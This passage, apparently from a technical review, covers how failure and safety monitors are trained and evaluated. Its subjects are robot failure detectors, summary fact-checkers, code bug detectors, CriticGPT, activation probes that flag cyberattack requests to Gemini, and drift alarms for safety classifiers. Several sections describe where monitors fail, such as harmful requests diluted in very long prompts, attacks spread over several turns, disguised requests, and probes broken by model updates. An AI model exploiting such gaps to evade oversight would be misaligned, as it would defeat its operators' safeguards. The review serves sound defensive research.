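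A monitor may also need retraining when the policy changes. In *Foresight* (2026), a monitor trained on runs of the policy π₀.₅ had an AUROC of 0.94 on runs of another policy, ACT. A monitor trained on ACT had an AUROC of 0.56 on π₀.₅. The runs of π₀.₅ include recoveries from mistakes, which a monitor trained only on ACT may misclassify as failures.

### Planted failures and natural ones

If one policy's failures can be a poor guide to another's, the failures FailGen plants may be a poor guide to both. In a planted slip, the gripper opens at a preset time, whereas a learned policy might grip a cup slightly too high and lose it with the gripper still closed. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) argues that listing every way to fail in advance is inherently hard, and trains monitors only on successes. In Liu and colleagues' tests, one monitor trained this way had a balanced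 accuracy of 0.86 with π₀ but only 0.53 with OpenVLA.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) provides the best measurement of the gap. It tests 13 detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, in which three-quarters of the failures happened naturally. The best detector was Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Each of the five detectors designed specifically for robot failures did worse than the general model it was built from.

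AHA wasn't among them, but Guardian, a later monitor trained on planted failures, was. Pacaud and colleagues made the failures in its real-robot training data from recordings of successes, either by changing the instruction or by replacing the final image with the first one so that the robot seemed to have done nothing. A monitor can catch the second kind just by checking whether the two images are identical. Guardian scored 0.85 on planted failures like those in its training data, but averaged 0.59 on the eight sources with natural failures.

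However, Guardian averaged only 0.63 on three other sources whose failures people had staged or constructed. Most of its drop therefore seems to come from being tested on failures that its own generator didn't produce, whether natural or not. *I-FailSense* (2025) fits this explanation. Its detector reached 89% on AHA's planted failures, where AHA itself reached 70%, but a version of it scored at chance (0.50) on FailBench.

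Some failures are also hard for any camera-based detector to detect. No detector scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole. Cropping the video to the important region raised Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797.

Pacaud and colleagues ran a policy on 92 simulated tasks, labelled three failures from each, and found a mix of failure types similar to the mix they had planted. This is some evidence in favour of planted failures, because it shows that the categories were sensible for that policy. However, two failures in the same category, such as two imprecise grasps, can look quite different.

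Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *World Models Dream of Success* that planted failures were more useful for training than natural ones. They trained a world model, which predicts the results of a robot's movements, on the same number of failures of one kind or the other. After training on planted failures, it rated successful movements 0.124 higher than failing ones on average, compared with 0.014 after training on a policy's own failures. One likely reason is that a planted failure begins exactly like a success, so the model can learn which later movement made the difference. But their main test set also consists of planted failures, which favours the model trained on them.

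*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) starts from real failures instead. It takes the recorded motion of a failed run and uses a video-generating model to show that motion in the scene of a successful run. The motion may succeed in its new setting, so each clip is labelled by the outcome it shows. After 75 generated clips were added to 66 real runs, the detector caught 33 of 36 failures, up from 28, and gave false alarms on none of 41 successful runs, down from 5. The test was small and used the same task as the training, moving reels of electronic parts. The method also needs a real failure to copy, so it can't prepare a monitor for a kind of mistake that nobody has recorded.

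## Checkers for text and code trained on planted errors

Planting an error in text takes less work than planting one in a robot demonstration, because it doesn't require a simulator. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained FactCC, a learned monitor for models that summarize news, on planted errors. FactCC takes an article and one sentence of its summary, and predicts whether the article supports the sentence. It doesn't need a correct summary for comparison, but it can't detect errors in the article itself.

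### One sentence corrupted each way

Kryściński and colleagues took single sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles and altered them with simple rules. Each original sentence was true to its article because it was copied from there. The table shows these rules applied to a made-up sentence from an article that also mentions York and 90 benches.

| Change | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mayor Chen said she would plant 400 trees in Leeds. | Correct |
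| Paraphrase | Mayor Chen announced that she would plant 400 trees in Leeds. | Correct |
| Name swap | Mayor Chen said she would plant 400 trees in York. | Incorrect |
| Number swap | Mayor Chen said she would plant 90 trees in Leeds. | Incorrect |
| Pronoun swap | Mayor Chen said he would plant 400 trees in Leeds. | Incorrect |
| Negation | Mayor Chen said she would not plant 400 trees in Leeds. | Incorrect |

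The new names and numbers come from the same article, so the checker can't catch them by looking for words that the article lacks. A translation program made the paraphrases by translating each sentence into another language, such as French or Chinese, and back into English. Without these paraphrases, the checker might learn to treat any change of wording as an error. The researchers also repeated or deleted random words without changing the label, because summarizers also make these mistakes.

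This produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them incorrect. Kryściński and colleagues used them to train BERT, a small language model from 2018. They had chosen the rules after studying the mistakes of real summarizers, but FactCC's training data, like AHA's, contained no outputs from the models the checker would monitor.

On 503 hand-labelled sentences from real summaries, FactCC's balanced accuracy was 74%. BERT models trained on existing datasets for logical inference and fact-checking scored about 52%, which is close to guessing. However, FactCC's F1 score was only 0.51, so at least one of its precision and recall was 0.51 or lower.

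That is too weak for a monitor working alone, but it may be enough to assist a person. A second version of FactCC highlights the suspicious words and the relevant part of the article. With these highlights, people took 21% less time to check a sentence and agreed with each other more often.

### How real summaries go wrong

Most of FactCC's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which are easy for a person to spot but hard to generate with rules. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) measured how much the kind of planted error matters. They trained checkers on FactCC's kind of error and on a subtler kind, which they created by taking the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model and treating any new information in it as false.

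The next table gives the accuracy of DAE, one of their checkers. DAE examines each grammatical link between two words in the summary and rejects the summary if any link is unsupported by the article. XSum is a collection of BBC articles.

| Articles | Planted errors used in training | New planted errors | Real summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | Swaps and negation | 95.4% | 76.7% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Poor paraphrases | 97.3% | 72.1% |
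| XSum | Swaps and negation | 94.3% | 51.2% |
| XSum | Poor paraphrases | 97.1% | 53.0% |

The checkers recognized planted errors almost perfectly, yet on XSum they were barely better than guessing. XSum uses the first sentence of each article as its summary, and that sentence often contains facts found nowhere else in the article. Summarizers trained on XSum therefore learn to add information that isn't in the article. When Goyal and Durrett examined 100 summaries by BART, a strong summarizer at the time, 60% of the errors were additions of this kind. FactCC's swaps never produce such additions, because every new name or number comes from the article.

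On CNN/Daily Mail, most errors occurred when a summarizer shortened a sentence or joined two. One summary placed two boys in critical condition in the US Virgin Islands, when they were in hospital after a trip there. All the names in the summary appear in the article, but the relation between them is wrong.

The mismatch also makes it hard to decide when to stop training. During training, accuracy on planted errors rose steadily while accuracy on real summaries fluctuated. A developer with only planted errors to test on could easily pick a poor version of the checker.

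Human labels greatly improved DAE's accuracy on XSum. It reached 78.7% after training on 2,000 real XSum summaries in which people had marked the wrong words. A variant trained with only a verdict on each whole summary reached 70.9%. But the checker trained on XSum's human labels scored just 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail.

Within XSum, checkers trained on some summarizers' errors also worked well on another's. Goyal and Durrett left each of four summarizers out of the training data in turn, and accuracy on its summaries changed by less than three points. However, all four were fairly old models. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine labelled datasets and grouped the summaries by the generation of the model that wrote them. On CNN/Daily Mail, the average balanced accuracy of nine checkers fell from 73% on the oldest group to 60% on the newest,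 which included BART. QAFactEval, a checker based on question answering, fell from 80% to 62%. On XSum there was no consistent trend.

Planted training errors can't explain all of this, since four of the nine checkers were just prompts given to ChatGPT. Tang and colleagues point out that the older summarizers made obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves. About 70% of the CNN/Daily Mail test summaries came from the oldest group, so a checker's overall score mostly reflected how well it caught errors that newer summarizers no longer made.

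### Errors written by language models

More recent checkers learn from errors written by a language model, which can be more varied than swapped names. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) reviews several of them. MiniCheck trains on examples generated by advanced language models. FactCG builds claims that link several facts from a knowledge graph, so the checker has to connect parts of a document. *FaithLens* (2025) takes documents and claims from public training sets and asks a large reasoning model for a verdict on each claim, with an explanation. It trains a checker on a filtered set of these answers, then uses reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and good explanations.

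*Hallucination Self-Play* criticizes such methods for using a fixed generator, whose errors follow patterns that the checker soon learns. It instead trains the generator along with the checker, so that the errors stay difficult to detect. Difficult errors may still differ from the ones that a deployed model makes.

*HalluPeer* (2026) tested whether checkers trained only on planted errors also catch real ones. The checkers look for false claims in peer reviews of scientific papers, and a language model inserted all the errors they were trained on. Human annotators found 20 false claims in 1,161 real reviews from a 2024 conference. The best-performing checker flagged all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%.

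This is a much better result than FactCC's successors had on XSum, but 20 cases are few. A checker that catches only 83% of errors in the long run would still catch all 20 about 2.5% of the time. The checker being tested would also be tiring to use, because its 22.1% false-alarm rate means about 250 false alarms, more than 12 for each real error.

The *HalluPeer* checkers' performance didn't depend much on which model inserted the errors. F1 scores generally changed by no more than 0.05 when two other models inserted them. But all three models followed the same list of error types, so this test gives little evidence of how well the checkers detect errors outside that list.

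*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a checker on GPT-4o-mini's answers to maths problems, without planting errors. The checker also worked well on maths answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Qwen model, but its developers concluded that it needed broader training data for code. As with the XSum summarizers, changing the task did more harm than changing the model. Such checkers read only text, whereas probes read a model's activations, so the same checker can monitor several models.

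Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, warn against comparing checkers by their published scores, because the test sets differ. Some contain natural errors, while others contain errors that researchers provoked or built. The sets also differ in whether they label whole answers, single claims or stretches of text. The same checker might score 90% on built errors and 75% on natural ones.

### Bug detectors and their false warnings

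Researchers have also trained bug detectors for code on planted errors. In a variable-misuse bug, the programmer uses the wrong variable, for example by multiplying a rectangle's width by itself instead of by its height. Researchers can create thousands of these bugs by randomly replacing variables in working code. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained a detector on such bugs, and it was almost perfect on new bugs planted the same way.

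They then made the test more realistic in two steps. Replacing the planted bugs with real ones from GitHub lowered the detector's precision by 7 points and recall by 56. Adding a realistic amount of correct code lowered precision to 3%, because correct functions outnumber buggy ones. He and colleagues cite an estimate of 2,000 correct programs for each buggy one, whereas the training data had equal numbers.

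Their remedy is to train the detector in two stages. The first stage, which teaches it what to look for, uses about 147,000 functions with planted bugs and as many correct ones. The second uses only 626 real bugs among about 119,000 correct functions. To find out which part helps, He and colleagues trained detectors in several ways and tested them on 336 real bugs among about 62,000 functions. The counts below are calculated from their precision and recall figures.

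| Training | Warnings | Real bugs found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | about 3,470 | 119 | 3% |
| Planted and real bugs mixed together | about 1,430 | 81 | 6% |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs at a realistic ratio | 59 | 21 | 36% |
| Planted bugs, then real bugs at a realistic ratio | 71 | 46 | 65% |

The realistic ratio removed nearly all the false warnings, but it also made the detector miss most of the bugs it had found before. Using real bugs in the second stage more than doubled the number found, with only 12 more warnings. A detector trained only on real bugs, without the first stage, never raised a warning. Mixing the planted and real bugs together also worked poorly, probably because the planted bugs outnumbered the real ones.

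The final detector still misses 86% of variable-misuse bugs. It is more than the old detector with a stricter threshold, since its average precision over all thresholds was three to four times as high. For wrong-operator bugs, such as < instead of >, precision rose from 10% to 52%, while recall fell only from 49% to 44%.

He and colleagues also ran the detector on 1,118 current GitHub repositories, where it gave 427 variable-misuse warnings. They checked 100 of the warnings by hand and found 50 bugs, 10 lesser problems such as unused variables, and 40 false alarms. The detector's precision was close to its precision on the test set, so the test set was a fair guide to how it performs in practice.

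### CriticGPT

Detectors like these look for one narrow kind of bug, whereas CriticGPT can comment on any problem in a piece of code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) presented this GPT-4-family model, which OpenAI trained to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer, and explains what is wrong with each.

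The training went like this.

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
3. The contractor rates three model-written critiques of the altered code, along with their own description of the bug. The ratings cover whether a critique mentions the inserted bug, whether it invents problems, and how good it is overall.
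4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trains CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

In use, a search program generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

reward + bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also contain more false ones.

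Planting a bug gives contractors a definite error that a good critique should mention. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed more when they knew of such a bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both natural and inserted bugs.

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in more than 80% of comparisons on inserted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's critiques only 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. Part of this drop may be due to the choice of natural bugs, all of which a human rater had already caught. They were less severe than the inserted bugs and easier for people to find.

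Other evidence does point to a gap in the critic itself. Without the search program, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was smaller on natural bugs than on inserted ones, and its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The search partly made up for this by producing longer critiques.

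CriticGPT was also used to look for errors that people had missed, in ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater with access to the critique agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's quality. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down that much only 6% of the time. Some raters may have been too easily persuaded by a critique, but the fourfold difference suggests that many of the problems were real.

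The other 76% of those reports were apparently false or minor. CriticGPT invents bugs and raises trivial objections less often than ChatGPT, but much more often than people do. In one published example, a function should open files only in a folder called "/safedir". The code checks whether the file's path starts with those characters, and CriticGPT correctly flags that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It also flags the function for opening files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else. Contractors who could edit CriticGPT's critiques removed some of the false claims, and the resulting critiques were still more complete than those by contractors working alone.

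The critics didn't significantly help contractors judge solutions to hard programming-contest problems. OpenAI sampled ChatGPT many times to get one solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors saw both, with a critique of each, and had to pick the correct one. The critics couldn't spot the bugs in these solutions.

### Bugs that nobody inserted

McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert bugs, in the hope that these would look more like a model's own mistakes. *BugPilot* (2025) instead has coding agents add a feature to a program and collects the bugs they introduce by accident. Models trained to repair these bugs got results 2% better, with half as many training examples, than models trained on deliberately inserted bugs. The paper didn't test critics, but a critic has to recognize the same bugs that these models repair.

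Selecting planted bugs that resemble real ones may also help. *RXSynth* (2026), a collection of generated Java bugs, cites work by Alrashedy and colleagues in which training on such a selection worked better than training on a larger unfiltered set. But human programmers' bugs aren't necessarily a good guide to the bugs in AI-written code. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites research that found ten bug patterns in model-written code that differ from human bugs.

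*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) directly compares recent reviewers' performance on planted and natural bugs. The code is written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each of 114 designs has a correct module and a buggy one, and 97 of the buggy modules are genuine failures by code-writing models. Twelve language models reviewed the modules one at a time, without running them. The table shows six of the twelve.

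| Reviewer | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

The best reviewers are far more reliable than those of CriticGPT's generation, and false alarms are now the larger problem for most of them. Common causes of false alarms were misunderstood Verilog rules and requirements that the reviewer had made up.

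For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had versions with a planted bug, usually a single changed operator. The twelve reviewers together missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 natural ones, so a test on planted bugs alone would have understated their miss rate by a factor of about three. A changed operator is easier to notice than a natural bug, which sits in code that a model wrote to look right. The reviewers were general-purpose models that hadn't trained on these planted bugs, so the planted bugs distorted only the test. The natural bugs came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of models, and stronger models may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

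Prompting the reviewers to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the false alarms and raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. By default, they gave a verdict and then a reason, and in 15 cases the reason contradicted the verdict. Asking for the same step-by-step reasoning after the verdict didn't help. Neither did taking a majority vote over five answers from one model, because the model usually made the same mistake each time.

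A reviewer can also flag a buggy module for the wrong reason. Mahmud had two other models compare each explanation with the actual bug, and used a third when they disagreed. Across all reviewers, 94% of the explanations for correctly flagged modules were right. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained only 41% of them.

One disadvantage of using natural bugs as test material is that someone has to confirm they are bugs. Mahmud started with 120 designs and found that six supposedly buggy modules worked exactly like the correct ones and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Before Mahmud removed them, those six accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers seemed to have missed.

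## Monitors that read a language model's internal activations

Text checkers trained on planted errors check a model's output, but the company that runs a language model can also monitor its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It does this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, as in the robot monitor SAFE. Google uses probes to look for harmful requests to its Gemini models.

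### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through dozens of layers. After each layer, every token has its own vector, often of 2,000 to 4,000 numbers. To train a probe, engineers run labelled texts through the unaltered model, save the vectors from one layer, and fit a classifier that predicts each text's label. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each token a score and averages the scores:

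f(S) = (1/n) Σ w·x_j

P(harmful) = σ(f(S) + b)

S is a text of n tokens, x_j is the vector of token j, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, w is (2, −1), and a text's two tokens have the vectors (3, 1) and (0, 2). The tokens' scores are 5 and −2, which average 1.5. If b is −0.5, the probability is σ(1), or 0.73.

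Averaging is one form of pooling, which combines token scores into a single score for the text. The choice of pooling method matters a great deal when texts vary in length.

A probe adds little computation because the deployed model computes the activations anyway. Having a second, equally capable language model check each request could double a company's computing costs. However, a probe requires access to the model's internals, and its weights fit only the model it was trained on.

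### Detecting harmful requests to Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because legitimate security work involves similar questions. The probes examine only the requests, so they can flag a request that Gemini would have refused, and they would miss an unsafe answer to an innocent question.

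The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts, and only 41 conversations in which an attack emerges over several turns. It had no long inputs. Kramár and colleagues made long test prompts, of up to about a million tokens, by placing a harmful request before, after or between whole repositories of harmless code.

Averaging a probe's token scores fails when a short harmful request sits in a very long prompt. Suppose the request has 20 tokens that score +10 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average is above 0. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the average is 4.5, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the request.

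An attention probe uses a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve more weight:

f(S) = Σ exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j)

Here y_j is the token's vector after a small neural network has transformed it, q determines the token's weight, and v determines its score. The real probes add up several such terms, called heads. Suppose each harmful token gets 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. The harmful tokens then get nearly all the weight in the short prompt but only about 6% in the long one, where the average is −0.3.

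Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe uses the highest token score for each head instead of an average, so harmless code can't dilute the score of a harmful request. But a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If one harmless token in ten million scored above the threshold, and tokens were independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm about 9% of the time.

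The design they selected is a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. The table compares it with other designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests. All figures are percentages. The harmless conversations are about security.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Several-turn attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | False alarms, harmless conversations |
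|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 82.1 | 9.8 |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
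| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 19.7 |

The selected probe missed 3% of long attacks, although it was trained only on short texts. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for million-token prompts don't fit in the processors' memory. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best ones. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one that missed 4.8% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.7% of long harmless prompts.

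The selected probe still misses a quarter of the attacks that develop over several turns, twice as many as Flash. A stretch of ten tokens can't contain a plan spread over several messages, and 41 training examples are few. The one probe that caught nearly all of these attacks also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations. The long prompts were artificial in that each contained a complete harmful request in one place, which suits a design that looks for its highest-scoring stretch.

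None of the monitors, including the language models, reliably caught requests that someone had deliberately disguised.

### Combining a probe with a language model

The selected probe flags 0.7% of short, harmless prompts. Attacks are rare, so these false alarms would far outnumber the attacks it catches.

Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade with two thresholds. It accepts requests that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model, Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, and some settings beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. However, most of the error bars overlap, and the best settings were chosen using the test data. Flash also can't catch an attack that the probe scores below the lower threshold, because it never receives the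 request.

"Error" here means a weighted average over the test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic is supposed to count ten times as much as a miss. Flash had an error of 2.04%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%, the selected probe 2.64% and the averaging linear probe 6.18%. These published figures correspond to a ratio of 25 to 1, however. At the stated 10 to 1, Flash's error would be about 3.1% and the selected probe's 4.2%. Kramár and colleagues write that a variant of their probe outperforms all the language models, but its error of 2.50% is lower only than that of the small Flash Lite. Still, coming close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost is a good result, and the work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

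### Predicting a model's wrong answers

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) used probes to detect when a model's answer is wrong. In their test, a language model reads eight noun-action pairs, followed by 64 random tokens, and must then name the action paired with one of the nouns. The pairs change every time, so the model can't answer from general knowledge.

When a model answered wrongly, its activations often still contained the correct action. On these wrong answers, a linear probe trained to predict the correct action from the activations beat random guessing among the eight actions by 20 percentage points on average across 14 models.

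The probe's confidence alone is therefore a poor error detector, because the probe can be confidently right while the model is wrong. It was no better than the model's own confidence. The useful signal is whether the two agree:

c = +(probe's confidence) if the probe and the model agree, −(probe's confidence) if they disagree

If the probe is 90% confident in "repair" and the model answers "deliver", the score c is −0.9, which suggests an error. Across 16 models, this score had an AUROC 0.079 higher than the model's own confidence. It beat the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which needs no probe, by only 0.025, a difference that could be due to chance.

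Ravulapalli and colleagues then froze the probes for six models and changed the task in three ways, using new words, new filler text or a different amount of filler. The score's average advantage over the model's confidence was 0.100, compared with 0.120 on the original task, and it was positive for every model under every change. With two changes at once, the average advantage fell to about 0.07, and for one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, the score did worse than confidence. These results are encouraging for frozen probes, but the shift test compared them only with confidence, not with entropy, the stronger baseline. The task also has one-word answers from a list of 25, so the results give little indication of how a probe would do on an essay or a program.

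### Moving a probe to new data or a new model

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, change what the probe takes as input. They choose a few hundred training examples as anchors and describe each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors:

angle(u, a) = arccos(u·a / (‖u‖ ‖a‖))

A text might be 30° from the first anchor, 75° from the second, and so on. With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, however many numbers the model's activations have. A probe trained on one model's angles can therefore run on another model's. Bakker and Louizos join the activation vectors from all the layers, so nobody has to choose a layer.

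One test took probes trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, and applied them to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using the same model. The probes had to predict, 128 tokens into a solution, whether the model would solve the problem correctly. The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.630 and the anchored one 0.753. The anchored probes also did better on every new trivia dataset. On guard tasks, where the probe predicts whether a safety classifier would call the model's answer unsafe, the anchored probes showed no average gain (0.779, compared with 0.783 for the ordinary probe).

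The anchors may not have covered the new guard data. Toxic-chat texts, which come from real conversations, lay further from the anchors when the anchors came from BeaverTails, a curated set. Probes moved both from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and to a new model had an AUROC of 0.651, compared with 0.796 in the other direction.

Results for new models varied as well. A trivia probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, nearly as high as a probe trained on the larger model. But maths probes transferred to GPT-OSS-20B scored only 0.524, while a probe trained on that model's own activations reached about 0.785. The activations therefore contained the information, but the transferred probes' weights didn't fit them. Without labels from the new model, an operator could easily mistake such a probe for a working one.

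Updating a model can have a similar effect. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested frozen probes after 12 kinds of update to two models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits, did little harm to the probes, while fine-tuning often made them worse. Some probes were seven times as fragile as others, and those for private data were the most fragile. Bakker and Louizos found that anchored probes held up better than ordinary ones in a similar test.

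An operator can check whether a model update has damaged a probe by measuring its false-alarm rate, at the existing threshold, on prompts known to be harmless. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), this check caught most of the damaging updates. Checking only how well the probe still ranked prompts missed most of them, because an update can move all the scores up or down without changing their order. A general test for distribution shift also caught most of the damaging updates, but it raised an alarm after about half of the harmless updates too.

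Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied the number of requests processed together and the precision of the arithmetic, and only 0.076% of the probes' classifications of identical prompts changed. But rounding differences sometimes led the model to write a different word, after which the two texts diverged, and 12.9% of the classifications of those texts changed. Typos can affect activations more directly. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a large change at the mistyped token that fades quickly over the following tokens, which suggests that probes based on the highest-scoring token are more affected by typos than probes that use a later one.

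### Learning only from safe text

All these probes need examples of what they should detect. The detector in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training only on safe text and flagging whatever looks unusual.

They first convert each activation vector into about 16,000 features, of which only about a hundred are active for any one text. The conversion uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild the activations from as few features as possible. They then sort about 206,000 safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters and keep only the features that are active most often. The score of a new text is its distance from the centre μ of the nearest cluster:

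score = Σ |z_j − μ_j|, summed over the features they kept

where z_j is the value of feature j. On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, this method had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a linear probe trained on unsafe examples. The gap is larger at a usable threshold. With false alarms on 5% of safe texts, the method caught between 26% and 68% of unsafe ones, and the linear probe caught at least 90%.

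A detector of unusual text also flags harmless text that is unfamiliar, as OOD detectors for images do with harmless images. Chen and colleagues added two new kinds of harmless text to the test, everyday sentence completions and ordinary requests for help. The threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe texts flagged between 12% and 92% of the new ones, depending on the model. AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, and was worse than random guessing on three of the six models.

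Labelling 1% of the unsafe texts and 1% of the new harmless ones fixed this problem. The unsafe texts and the new harmless ones mostly fell into different clusters, so Chen and colleagues could rescale the scores separately in each cluster. AUROC rose to at least 0.96, and the false-alarm rate on the new texts fell to 4.1% or lower. But the method then needs unsafe examples after all, and the labelled harmless texts were of the same two kinds as those in the test, so a third kind could cause the same problem.

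### Drift alarms for safety classifiers

An operator could also look for changes in a safety monitor's scores over time. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this on four classifiers that score how unsafe a prompt is from its text. The same method would work on a probe's scores.

The alarm uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. The statistic is the largest difference, across all possible scores, between the share of recent prompts at or below a score and the share of early prompts at or below it. If 95% of early prompts but only 70% of recent ones score below 0.5, the statistic is at least 0.25. To set the threshold, Leong ran 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest value of the statistic in each, and took the 97th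 percentile of those values. This threshold controls false alarms only over streams about as long as those 50, whereas a confidence sequence controls them over streams of any length.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five new sources, such as reworded harmful prompts or prompts in Singlish. Leong ran 800 streams and counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and there was no alarm in a matching stream without a change. The test raised an alarm in all 800 streams, and 694 of them (86.8%) counted as detections. The other 106 had false alarms rather than missed changes. With a window of 100, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average, and the delay ranged from 24 to 94 prompts across combinations of classifier and source.

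These figures don't measure how well the alarm detects a failing classifier. The early prompts were harmless and the later ones mostly harmful, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have risen and triggered the alarm. If a new kind of harmful prompt scored as low as harmless ones, the classifier would miss every one, but the scores would hardly change and the alarm would not go off.

Harmless changes can also cause false alarms. When Leong mixed in code, creative writing and longer conversations, false alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative mixture reduced them to 2.6%, but the operator has to know the mixture in advance. Measuring overall drift can also miss harmful changes. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, point out that abuse of one group can increase while the text as a whole changes little. They therefore track several signals,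 but the one that directly measures missed toxic comments needs labels.

### Why the abstention step failed

After an alarm, Leong's system uses conformal prediction to try to abstain on prompts that the classifier can no longer judge reliably.

1. For each of 300 old, labelled prompts, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
2. Find the value q that about 90% of these results don't exceed.
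3. For a new prompt, keep every label for which 1 minus its probability is at most q.
4. If exactly one label remains, use it. Otherwise, abstain.

If new prompts are like the old ones, the labels kept in step 3 include the correct one about 90% of the time. This no longer holds after a shift, so the system gives more weight to old prompts that resemble the new ones. It finds them by training a small classifier to tell old prompts from new ones by their activations. It limits the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

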